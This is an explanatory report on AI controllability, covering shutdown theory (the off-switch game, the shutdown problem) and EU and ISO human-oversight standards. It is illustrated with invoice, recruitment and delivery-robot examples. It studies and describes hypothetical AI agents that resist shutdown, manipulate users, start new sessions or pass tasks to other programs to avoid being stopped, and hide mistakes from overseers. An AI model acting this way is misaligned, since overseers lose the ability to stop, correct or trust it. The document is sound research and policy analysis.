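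Suppose the invoice agent is considering an urgent payment. With probability 0.6 the invoice is genuine and paying it is worth +10 to the company. With probability 0.4 it is forged and paying it is worth −10. The agent's options have these average values:

- Paying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an accountant who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the accountant approves the genuine invoice and stops the forged one.

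The agent does best by waiting, even though it thinks the invoice is probably genuine, because the person's decision gives it information it didn't have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Real accountants make mistakes. If this one errs with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. That is better than paying at once only if e is below 0.4, the probability that the invoice is forged. With these payoffs, an agent that would otherwise pay should defer only to someone who would be wrong less often than the agent.

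| Agent's confidence that the invoice is genuine | Value of paying at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring wins if the judge errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

The more confident the agent is, the less it gains by waiting for the judge's decision, and the better the judge has to be for waiting to be worthwhile. A test of the off switch wouldn't reveal this, because the agent's confidence affects its incentive to bypass the switch but not how well the switch works.

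An agent that is completely certain has a reason to defer only if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always regard this as a fault. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Their model of human error also favors deferring more than the arithmetic above does, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the agent would do for any combination of beliefs and human errors.

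Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty lowers the value an agent can produce, and that the loss is steeper when the agent has more actions to choose from.

The agent's uncertainty must also be about the right thing. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this criticism, which came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer but no reason to let them object to the paperclips. Soares and colleagues made a similar point about an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still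 resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. With other sources, an agent might disable the switch, find out for itself what is best, and then decide. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), private information can make it optimal for an agent not to defer even to a perfectly rational person. This could happen if the invoice agent has read a supplier's message about a new bank account and cannot show it to the accountant.

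### Formal definitions of human control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned these ideas into definitions that are precise enough for proofs. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might manipulate users into staying, or open a new chat window when they ask it to shut down. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

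1. It is obedient, which they write as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Here H = 0 is a request to shut down, S = 0 means that the system and any others it has created have shut down, and "do" means that the request comes about by outside intervention. The system must therefore obey even requests that this person wouldn't normally make.
2. It ensures that the person is vigilant. A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, carrying on would be worse than stopping.
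3. It is cautious, which means that shutting it down would do no harm on average.

Carey and Everitt proved that such a system does no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person requests shutdown and the obedient system stops. In every other case, the system either stops or does at least as well by continuing. Overall, the result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which the third condition makes harmless.

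That third condition covers a case that ISO/IEC's two conditions for controllability do not. Suppose a company has dismissed everyone who knew how to pay its suppliers. The invoice agent's stop command works, but nobody dares to use it because the company would then miss its payments. ISO/IEC would count the missed payments as a cost of control, but its two conditions set no limit on that cost.

The second condition depends on the person as well as the system. The same invoice agent could meet the definition with an alert accountant and fail it with a tired one, so a manufacturer couldn't certify before delivery that the agent meets it.

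Carey and Everitt also show that good results don't guarantee control. They call a system "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. One version of their chatbot counts as shutdown aligned even though it manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user requests, because it has worked out the user's real preferences and acts on them. If the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, however, the same chatbot would do worse than one that shut down. A rule that covered only a system's objective could therefore allow a system that nobody controls.

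Carey and Everitt examined three earlier methods, including utility indifference and the approach behind the off-switch game, and found that none always produces a shutdown instructable system. Their own algorithm produces one whenever that is possible, but it needs the person's true utility function as an input, and anyone who had that function could build a system to maximise it. Their definitions may be more useful to testers, because they describe behaviour and don't require access to a system's internals.

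### When a system's preferences start to matter

MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, doesn't know that people could switch it off and can't prevent them from doing so. Thornley explains in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what people want. If an agent knows about the switch and can interfere with it, the result also depends on what the agent wants, or acts as if it wants. TS 8200's two conditions suit systems like MuZero because these systems only need to be able to obey.

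Thornley proved three theorems about agents with harmless-looking features, such as a preference between two options that stays the same when a third becomes available. The first shows that an agent that prefers outcomes in which its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. The second suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. An invoice agent that never plans beyond tonight has no reason to prevent a shutdown next month, but it also can't schedule next month's payments.

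Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would try to do well however long it runs, but wouldn't try to run longer.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disagrees with both the diagnosis and the remedy. The first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. Thorstad compares it to a dog that prefers to eat something it found on a walk but, once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. An agent learns from a shutdown request that people foresee harm, and if it has some regard for their wishes, it may then prefer to stop. Thornley points out that nobody has found a reliable way to make agents always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent could fall well short of that and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

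Thorstad objects that the remedy makes agents less useful. In a small grid game, an agent can finish after two moves, or press a button that adds three moves and collect both coins on the board. An agent trained to be neutral about the length of the game chooses between the short and long versions at random, so on average it collects fewer coins. A company might accept this loss in an agent with access to its bank account. Thorstad advises first finding out how likely agents are to resist.

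### Control that responds to reasons

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction in the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for control that keeps people morally responsible. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, its outcomes must always be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation.

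They argue that the ability to intervene is not enough, because a person might press a button by reflex when a light goes on, or only be able to influence the less important parts of a process. The delivery robot that forces pedestrians off the kerb is controllable in ISO/IEC's sense, but its behaviour doesn't respond to its operators' good reason to keep pedestrians out of the road. It fails the tracking condition until somebody retrains it, which makes tracking much closer to goal-level control than anything in TS 8200's definitions.

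Tracking is hard to test, however, because the people involved may have conflicting reasons. The robot's developer may want fast deliveries while the operator wants to avoid complaints. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their conditions as general design requirements, so somebody still has to work out which reasons matter for a particular use.

According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the United States avoided the word "control" in a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons because it might suggest a machine that depends on constant human input. The directive refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which comes from careful design and testing and rests on trust in how the machine performs. TS 8200's two conditions are about direct control, although its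 clauses on design and testing may also support the indirect kind.

### Control that doesn't need the system's cooperation

One can also argue that a standard on controllability should not cover a system's goals. If the means of control don't depend on the system's cooperation, its objective matters less. An administrator who cancels the invoice agent's bank login stops the payments whatever the agent has learned, and a spending limit works even if nobody knows what the agent is pursuing. This approach fits ISO/IEC's idea that an external agent controls the system. It is also easier to test, because an auditor can check who holds the bank password but has no comparable way to check what an agent is inclined to do.

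*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers how a system far more capable than people could stay correctable. The system might value accepting constraints, but giving it that value is itself the alignment problem. Otherwise, people would need constraints that no amount of intelligence could get around, and researchers have not demonstrated any for systems that capable. The paper leaves open the possibility that a capable system would conclude through its own reasoning that accepting correction is worthwhile.

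Those limits may matter little for a simple invoice agent today. Soares and colleagues say it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. They think the difficulty starts when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. They advise against building such an agent so that it "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because it might find a way around barriers its designers thought were solid.

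Even with less capable systems, external control depends on somebody noticing the problem. The accountant can suspend the agent that splits invoices only after spotting the pattern, and the money may be gone by then. A spending limit wouldn't help if the agent kept its payments below it.

A system that keeps learning can also become hard to correct even if it doesn't resist correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) distinguishes controllability, defined as how far people can constrain an agent's observable behaviour, from "teachability", the agent's lasting ability to learn from correction as it modifies itself. After months of nightly updates, an invoice agent might have so little capacity left to adapt that a correction changes how it treats one supplier but not the next. The company could still stop such an agent by cancelling its bank login, but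 retraining would no longer work, so the company would have to replace the agent or restore an earlier version. The paper recommends protecting some of an agent's capacity to learn from future corrections.

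## European law, 2023 to 2026: from Article 14 to a draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will turn part of what TS 8200 describes into a legal duty, but only for high-risk systems. Annex III to the Act lists many of these, including software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether somebody should get a loan. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't on the list.

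### What an overseer must be able to do

Earlier EU laws that required human control didn't define its scope or tools. As Ho-Dac and Martinez point out, companies had to work these out, or a judge did in a dispute. Article 14 is more specific and requires providers, the companies that market a system under their own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

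A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures that the deployer, the organisation using the system, must carry out. The deployer's other duties include suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise, according to VDE, a German electrical engineering association.

Article 14 also lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies the list to the recruiter and compares it with the public part of TS 8200.

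| Ability under Article 14 | Example | Closest match in TS 8200 | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | The recruiter knows that the tool misreads foreign diplomas, and notices when everyone gets the same score | The system can represent its states to a controller | The understanding |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter remembers that people tend to accept a ranking unchecked | None | All of it |
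| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 isn't an 80% chance of success in the job | States that are meaningful to the business | The meaning of a single output |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard its output | The recruiter reads the applications without the ranking | None | All of it |
| Override an output | The recruiter moves an applicant from 80th place to 5th | A control applied at a control point | Little |
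| Reverse an output | The recruiter withdraws a rejection that has already gone out | A transition back to an earlier state | Undoing effects outside the system |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The recruiter halts the tool without leaving half the rejections sent | Control points, executable instructions and the safe state | Little |

The match is close for abilities that involve giving the system an instruction, but poor for those that depend on the recruiter's own judgement. A recruiter can disregard an output without giving the system any instruction, but only if the employer lets them ignore the ranking. Testing the software cannot show whether the employer does.

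The table omits transfer of control because Article 14 covers what an overseer can do but not how one overseer hands over to another. TS 8200 could help with this, for instance when a recruiter goes on leave and a colleague needs both the "override" and the "stop" function.

A second program that checks the rankings overnight could be a controller under TS 8200, but it can't satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight by natural persons. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the article generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

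### Why Europe did not simply adopt TS 8200

The European Commission first asked for standards on 22 May 2023, before the Act was law. The request covered ten areas, with human oversight as the fifth. Five days earlier, the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), had published *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), a study of the standards then under consideration. The study found that international standards already partly covered the Act's requirements, and that planned European work would address many of the gaps.

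The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request. It kept the ten areas but aligned the details with the final Act. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays, so the Commission also set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the decision.

The new request allows a harmonised standard to build on ISO or IEC standards only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations. The request doesn't mention TS 8200, so one has to judge the specification's compatibility by these criteria.

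Even if CEN and CENELEC had adopted TS 8200 unchanged, its document type would have limited its legal effect. As a European technical specification, it would have been what the Commission calls a "deliverable", which could support the Act, but following it would not have created a presumption of conformity.

The Commission wants the standard on human oversight to fully cover every element of Article 14, including automation bias. The public part of TS 8200 does not address automation bias, so the committee would also have had to add to the specification.

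The JRC's 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, contains two further criteria that seem to count against TS 8200. One is that a document containing only guidance and recommendations can't support a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC call TS 8200 primarily guidance, but it also has a short clause of requirements, so it could still meet this criterion if that clause uses "shall".

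The other criterion is whom a standard protects. According to the JRC, international standards work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The JRC's description partly fits TS 8200. How much a "stable" system may vary under the specification depends on business needs, but the introduction also mentions the safety of users and other persons.

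Fundamental rights are harder to find in TS 8200. If the ranking tool consistently placed older applicants lower, it could still be stable and obey every command. Whether it was in a safe state would depend on whether somebody had decided that age discrimination counts as an "unwanted consequence", a choice the Act doesn't leave to the provider.

The JRC also expects a standard to set out how to test whether oversight prevents or reduces risks, with people taking part where necessary. A test of TS 8200's two conditions can be run without people, so passing it would not be enough to meet this expectation.

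The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, had declined that year to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC because of the specific European context. The trustworthiness project includes human oversight.

But JTC 21 doesn't reject all international documents. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, as an ISO/IEC-led parallel project that may support the Act's record-keeping rules. CEN and CENELEC also planned to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 directly, but not to harmonise it.

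A European standard could still borrow material from TS 8200, such as its definition of "safe state", a term the Act doesn't define. Merely citing TS 8200 would achieve little, because under the Commission's rules a clause that only points to another standard can't count as covering the legal requirements that standard addresses. Under the same rules, drafters should also avoid chains of references, in which one standard relies on another that relies on a third.

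### How human oversight got its own draft

JTC 21 began with a single text for several subjects. It circulated a working draft of the trustworthiness framework to national experts on 12 November 2024, with comments due by 10 December, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). The Serbian standards register, in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), lists what became Part 1, prEN 18229-1, under the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight". (The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

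In February 2026 human oversight was still in Part 1. ETUC reported that the working group had revised the text over the winter and sent it to the Commission ahead of the public enquiry. The committee then split the text. On 11 March, the first day of a scheduled JTC 21 plenary, a new project called "Transparency and human oversight" entered the register as Part 3, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

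By the end of May, the title of Part 3 no longer included "transparency" either. The May draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Guides written before the split, including VDE's, still list Part 1 as the upcoming standard on human oversight.

The British version of Part 3 came out for comment on 30 July 2026 (BSI, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), almost a year after the Commission's deadline. The German version followed on 7 August and was open for comment until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

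The split has a practical advantage. National bodies can now approve the logging text even if they reject the one on oversight.

### What prEN 18229-3 covers

According to its scope, which BSI published, the draft contains "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance". Unlike TS 8200, it was written for the Act from the start. An annex matches the draft's clauses to the Act's articles, and the Commission requires such an annex to identify any relevant requirement that the standard doesn't cover.

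DIN has also published the table of contents, which lists the clause on human oversight as running from page 13 to page 26. The clause's headings show which subjects the committee chose but not what a provider must do about each, so the examples below are only illustrations.

**Time to react.** The clause starts with risk management, which requires a provider to identify risk scenarios. A separate heading covers the "reaction timeframe". Suppose the ranking tool finishes on Friday at 5 pm and sends rejections automatically after 24 hours. A recruiter who returns on Monday at 9 am has had no working time to stop them. Counting the delay in working hours would solve this.

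Protection software that disconnects a faulty power line may have to act within a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each action. The draft has a heading for this situation, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". A sensible rule would require the provider to show that human intervention is infeasible, not just expensive, and to limit in advance what the software may do. Another heading, "Overload and conflict", probably covers overseers who get too many alerts, like the operator with 19 requests an hour.

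The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A recruiter might reread a sample of rejected applications every month, or get an alert when nobody over 50 appears among the top 100 applicants. Continuous monitoring is more suitable for control rooms than for recruitment.

Retrospective review requires the fewest resources of these, but it needs large samples. Suppose the tool has rejected 1,000 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and a reviewer checks 50 of those rejections at random. Even a reviewer who recognises every mistake has only about a 65% chance of finding at least one. The reviewer would have to check about 140 to raise that chance to 95%.

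This category also goes beyond TS 8200's idea of control, in which a controller intervenes in a system's functioning. By the time someone reviews the rejections, the tool may have finished and been switched off. The review can still help the applicants if the company can reverse its decisions.

Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. The draft standard has one heading on awareness of this bias and another on testing for it, so it may require more than the article's wording does. A provider could test recruiters, for example, by placing a few plainly unqualified applicants near the top of a ranking and counting how many recruiters invite them to an interview.

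The two headings share page 21 with the start of the next clause, so the committee has room to require a test but little room to explain how many people it should involve or what result counts as a pass. If the requirement is vague, a provider could meet it with a test that is too easy.

Disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition each have their own heading under "functional requirements", so the committee treats them as functions for people to use. To support "disregard", the provider might let recruiters hide the ranking, or record a different decision without writing a long justification. Otherwise, recruiters can ignore the tool in theory, but it takes them ten minutes each time.

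"Reverse" is the hardest to provide. The company can withdraw a rejection, but the applicant may have accepted another job by then. A reverse function works best with a delay, so that the recruiter can act before the output has effects outside the system.

The phrase "safe state transition" is weak evidence of borrowing from TS 8200. TS 8200 defines both "safe state" and "transition", but Article 14 itself uses "safe state", and engineers have long used both terms.

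The remaining headings include training material for overseers, measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, and limits on the residual risk in such cases. Remote biometric identification gets about as much space as all four intervention functions together. One of its headings covers keeping the human reviewers independent of each other, since a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

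The European draft has no headings for transfer of control or for systems that keep learning, both of which TS 8200 covers. The second omission is more surprising, since the Commission's request specifically mentions the risks of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The committee may cover both subjects under another heading, such as the review of oversight assignments, or in another standard.

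### Whether it cites TS 8200, and what happened in the enquiry

The published headings don't show whether prEN 18229-3 cites TS 8200. A citation could appear in three places: the normative references, which list documents that users must also apply; the definitions, which name their sources; and the bibliography. The normative references take up less than a page. Those in the logging draft don't include TS 8200, only two European drafts, on risk management and quality management, and the ISO/IEC logging standard. Part 3 covers a different subject, so its list may differ.

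Anyone who wants to check has to buy the draft, which costs at least €105.20 from DIN. Ho-Dac and Martinez see this as one of the main differences between a law and a standard, because laws are free to read, while standards bodies charge for their texts and write them in private. JTC 21's ongoing projects are confidential.

That may change. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, although a draft is not yet a harmonised standard. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in developing AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

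Neither DIN nor CEN and CENELEC appear to have published a result of the enquiry by early December 2026. Drafts can fail at this stage, as prEN 18286, the draft on quality management, did in January 2026. It drew 1,288 comments, and too few national members supported it, representing too small a share of the population. The project continued, and by May the logging draft referred to it as "FprEN 18286", the label for a final draft.

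The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. If the oversight standard isn't finished by then, the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue a new one, because a harmonised standard must be based on a request.

### When the duties apply

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for systems in Annex III, and from August 2027 for those in products under Annex I. Lawmakers postponed both dates in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The recitals of that law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

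The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the ranking tool, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, they apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14 (in Section 2).

The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk rules apply only once standards and other support tools were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that December. The final law sets fixed dates instead. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that the delay gives the committee time to publish its standards, but the duties will apply even if the committee hasn't published them by then.

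Without a harmonised standard, a provider would have to show directly that its system meets Article 14. It could, for example, use TS 8200 as part of its evidence for the stop function.

In October 2026 the Commission also proposed wider use of external technical specifications under certain conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If adopted, the proposal could give documents such as TS 8200 another way into European law, depending on those conditions. It would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards aren't ready.

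The delivery robot probably counts as machinery, which the Omnibus took out of the Act's full high-risk regime. The Commission must write the high-risk requirements, including those in Article 14, into the EU's machinery rules, where they should apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments. A finished EN 18229-3 could therefore matter to robot makers too.

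### Does any of it concern goals?

None of the draft's headings suggests that it covers goal-level control. The word "objectives" appears once, as the heading of clause 5.1. That subclause opens the clause on human oversight, so the word almost certainly refers to the aims of oversight, not those of the AI system. The only training mentioned in the headings is for the overseers. This is consistent with Article 14, which covers overseeing systems while they are in use.

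Oversight can still expose a bad objective. Suppose the provider trained the ranking tool on a company's past hiring decisions, and the tool learned to rank applicants higher if they resemble the current staff. A recruiter who reviews the rejections might notice the pattern and override some of the rankings, but none of the four intervention functions retrains the tool.

Other parts of the Act come closer. The Commission's request defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task for which it was designed. By that definition, a tool designed to find qualified applicants is inaccurate if it looks for familiar ones instead. JTC 21 is also drafting prEN 18283, a standard on bias that comes from training data or the design of the algorithm. Together, the accuracy and bias requirements could force the provider to correct what the tool has learned. But they address particular faults, and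 a provider could meet both without asking what the tool selects for.

The Omnibus may have narrowed the Act's reach over the delivery robot's objective. Under its recitals, software has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended solely for "service efficiency" does not qualify. A route planner that learned to save time by forcing pedestrians off the kerb might therefore have no safety function if a separate program handled the braking. If one program did both jobs, it would have a safety function.

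The committee has little freedom to fill these gaps. Its task is to specify what Article 14 already requires, and a harmonised standard must not contradict the Act's purpose and scope. Ho-Dac and Martinez also draw an analogy with Court of Justice rulings that only the EU's legislators may set essential rules, which are those that involve political choices. Whether companies must inspect and correct the goals their systems have learned looks like a political choice.

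## Building a requirement on the specification: the human-oversight guide and what alignment would add

The first document to build on TS 8200 is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, a future International Standard. Its scope includes the sentence "This document extends ISO/IEC TS 8200". ISO/IEC (2025) assigned it to Working Group 3, the trustworthiness group that is also responsible for TS 8200.

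In October 2024 the project was still in its preparatory stage, according to a working-group report hosted by BIS, India's standards body. ISO/IEC (2024) opened a ballot on the committee draft on 20 December 2024. ISO/IEC (2025) put the draft International Standard to a twelve-week vote on 24 November 2025, and by late June 2026 ISO had registered a final draft. ISO (2026) did not list it among the standards published in July or the final drafts put to a vote that month, so it was still unpublished at the start of August. Committees can skip the final draft if they make no technical changes after the twelve-week vote. This committee did not skip it, so the text has probably changed since November 2025.

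The guide's four-sentence scope differs from that of TS 8200 in several ways. It covers "human control and monitoring", which it calls human oversight, so a person is in charge, whereas TS 8200 allows the controller to be a human or a machine. Some researchers distinguish the two terms, using "control" for the ability to act directly and "oversight" for watching, with or without intervening. The guide is for all types of organisation, so its audience includes both the maker of an invoice agent and a company that only uses one.

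The guide also applies throughout an AI system's life cycle, which in ISO/IEC's vocabulary starts long before anyone uses the system. A person who reviews training results and sends the model back for more training could therefore be exercising what the guide calls human oversight. That would be closer to goal-level control than a stop button is, although the guide's scope doesn't mention objectives.

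The human-oversight guide is an International Standard, which ranks above a technical specification, but it contains only guidance. TS 8200 has a clause of requirements, so a customer may find more to enforce in the specification than in the standard that extends it. In Europe, guidance alone can't give a presumption of conformity. The European draft prEN 18229-3 might, because its scope, as published by BSI, includes requirements as well as guidance.

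### Where European rules mention alignment

European law comes closest to addressing alignment in its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Recital 110 of the AI Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that the most capable of these models could pose.

A recital explains a law's reasons and can influence how a court reads it, but it creates no duty by itself. The duty is in Article 55, which requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, including its sources. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

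The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting this duty. Signing is voluntary, but signatories with the most capable models must always consider four risks, including loss of control. The Code describes this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Shutting down a model is an operational intervention, but modifying it can include changing what it has learned to pursue.

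The Code also lists "propensities", a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, as possible sources of risk. They include misalignment with human intent or values and harmful resistance to having the model's goals modified. TS 8200's two conditions for controllability cover only what a system is able to do, not its propensities.

However, the Code sets no pass mark for any of these tendencies. Signatories define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, subject to supervision by the Commission's AI Office. They must define those levels in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. A provider could therefore base its levels only on whether a model can evade oversight, and consider its tendency to do so elsewhere in the assessment.

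These duties fall outside the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing. The JRC pointed out that the Commission's original request covered high-risk systems and excluded the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. The 2025 request kept the same ten areas. The standards should still work for a high-risk system that contains a general-purpose model. A provider who builds a recruitment tool on a large language model will therefore have to make the whole tool fit for human oversight, while misalignment in the underlying model remains a matter for that model's provider.

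The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, so it may get only the checks on its underlying model. Its maker can retrain that model every night without taking over the model provider's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if doing so uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Nightly lessons from a few accountants use far less. The checks may therefore miss the stage at which the agent learns to split invoices.

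A harmonised standard could eventually cover the general-purpose models themselves, but the Commission would have to request it first. Until such a standard exists, Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance.

### Standards for agents

Work on standards for AI agents is at an early stage. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), one working group expects to look for potential projects on agents and human-machine teaming over 36 months, and another lists data management for agentic AI for the next 12 months. The plan puts a specification on testing systems with continuous learning at five years or more.

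No project title in ISO's June 2026 catalogue for SC 42 mentions agents or alignment. The catalogue does include projects on human-machine teaming, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and functional safety. The functional safety project, TS 22440, has a part called "Requirements", and SC 42 planned a joint ballot on it with the European committee JTC 21. A rule about reaching a safe state in time might fit there better than in a guide, because functional safety engineers already specify safe states and time limits for machinery.

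The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It focuses on agents' security and identity and how agents from different makers work together. Identity matters for controllability because an agent has to identify whose instructions to follow. But an agent with a verified identity and a secure connection can still have learned the wrong objective.

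### A stop rule in TS 8200's terms

A legislator, or a customer drafting a contract, could use TS 8200's vocabulary to write a short binding rule. This wording is an illustration and doesn't come from any law or standard:

> On a valid instruction from a controller, the system shall enter a named safe state within a set time. The system shall not act to prevent or delay this.

The rule sets a time limit and bans interference. For the invoice agent, the named state could be "suspended", in which the bank refuses the agent's requests, and the time limit could be five seconds.

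The rule shows a gap in the agent's state table, which allows "suspend" only while the agent is paying. The rule has no such restriction, so the designer would have to add the command to "drafting" and "awaiting approval". That would have covered the runaway accounting agent, although the agent could still have made about 20 more requests within the five-second limit.

The time limit also needs a defined start. If the clock starts when the agent receives the instruction, an agent with a dead network connection never breaks the rule. If it starts when the accountant presses the button, the maker is responsible for the company's network. One compromise is to start the clock on receipt but require the agent to suspend itself whenever it loses contact with its controller for 30 seconds.

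An instruction to suspend the agent should count as "valid" only if it comes from someone or something authorized to give it. The maker could keep a register of the people and programs allowed to suspend the agent, and the control part could check each instruction against it. The register can list more people and programs for stopping the agent than for approving payments, because wrongly accepting a stop usually does less harm than wrongly refusing one.

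If the agent is out of control, someone can still suspend it by cancelling its bank login. With that fallback, meeting the time limit is mostly ordinary engineering. The ban on interference is closer to corrigibility, because it concerns what the agent does about being stopped.

| What the invoice agent does | Time limit | Ban on interference |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes a transfer already under way and stops after 3 seconds | Met | Met, if the rule lets it finish a transaction |
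| Stops after 9 seconds because the server is overloaded | Broken | Met |
| Carries on until the control part cancels its bank login after 4 seconds | Met | Unclear |
| Stops after 2 seconds, having just passed tonight's payments to another program | Met | Broken |
| Stops after 2 seconds, then splits invoices again once it resumes | Met | Met |

The third row is unclear because carrying on with a task isn't obviously the same as acting to prevent a stop. Tests by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues showed that this case is realistic. "Act to prevent" also refers to a purpose, which a tester can't observe.

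The drafter could list forbidden actions, such as changing access rights, editing the activity log, giving the controller false information, and starting programs that keep running after the agent stops. Such a list is easier to test than a ban on any action that delays a stop, which would also apply to an agent that slows the server by reconciling a large ledger. A capable agent might still find a method that isn't on the list, so the time limit has to remain as a backstop.

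The ban also misses some cases because it applies only after someone gives an instruction to stop. An agent can avoid being stopped by hiding a mistake so that nobody thinks of pressing the button. To cover this, the rule would need a separate duty to report mistakes, which is harder to test because the tester has to know about the mistake already.

### How many trials a claim needs

Even if the agent obeys all 300 stop commands in a test, it may still disobey others. If the trials are independent and each has a failure probability of p, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% failure rate would therefore have about a 4.9% chance of obeying all 300 commands.

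To find the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence, the tester sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The table applies this to 1,000 companies that each give their agent 100 stop commands a year.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
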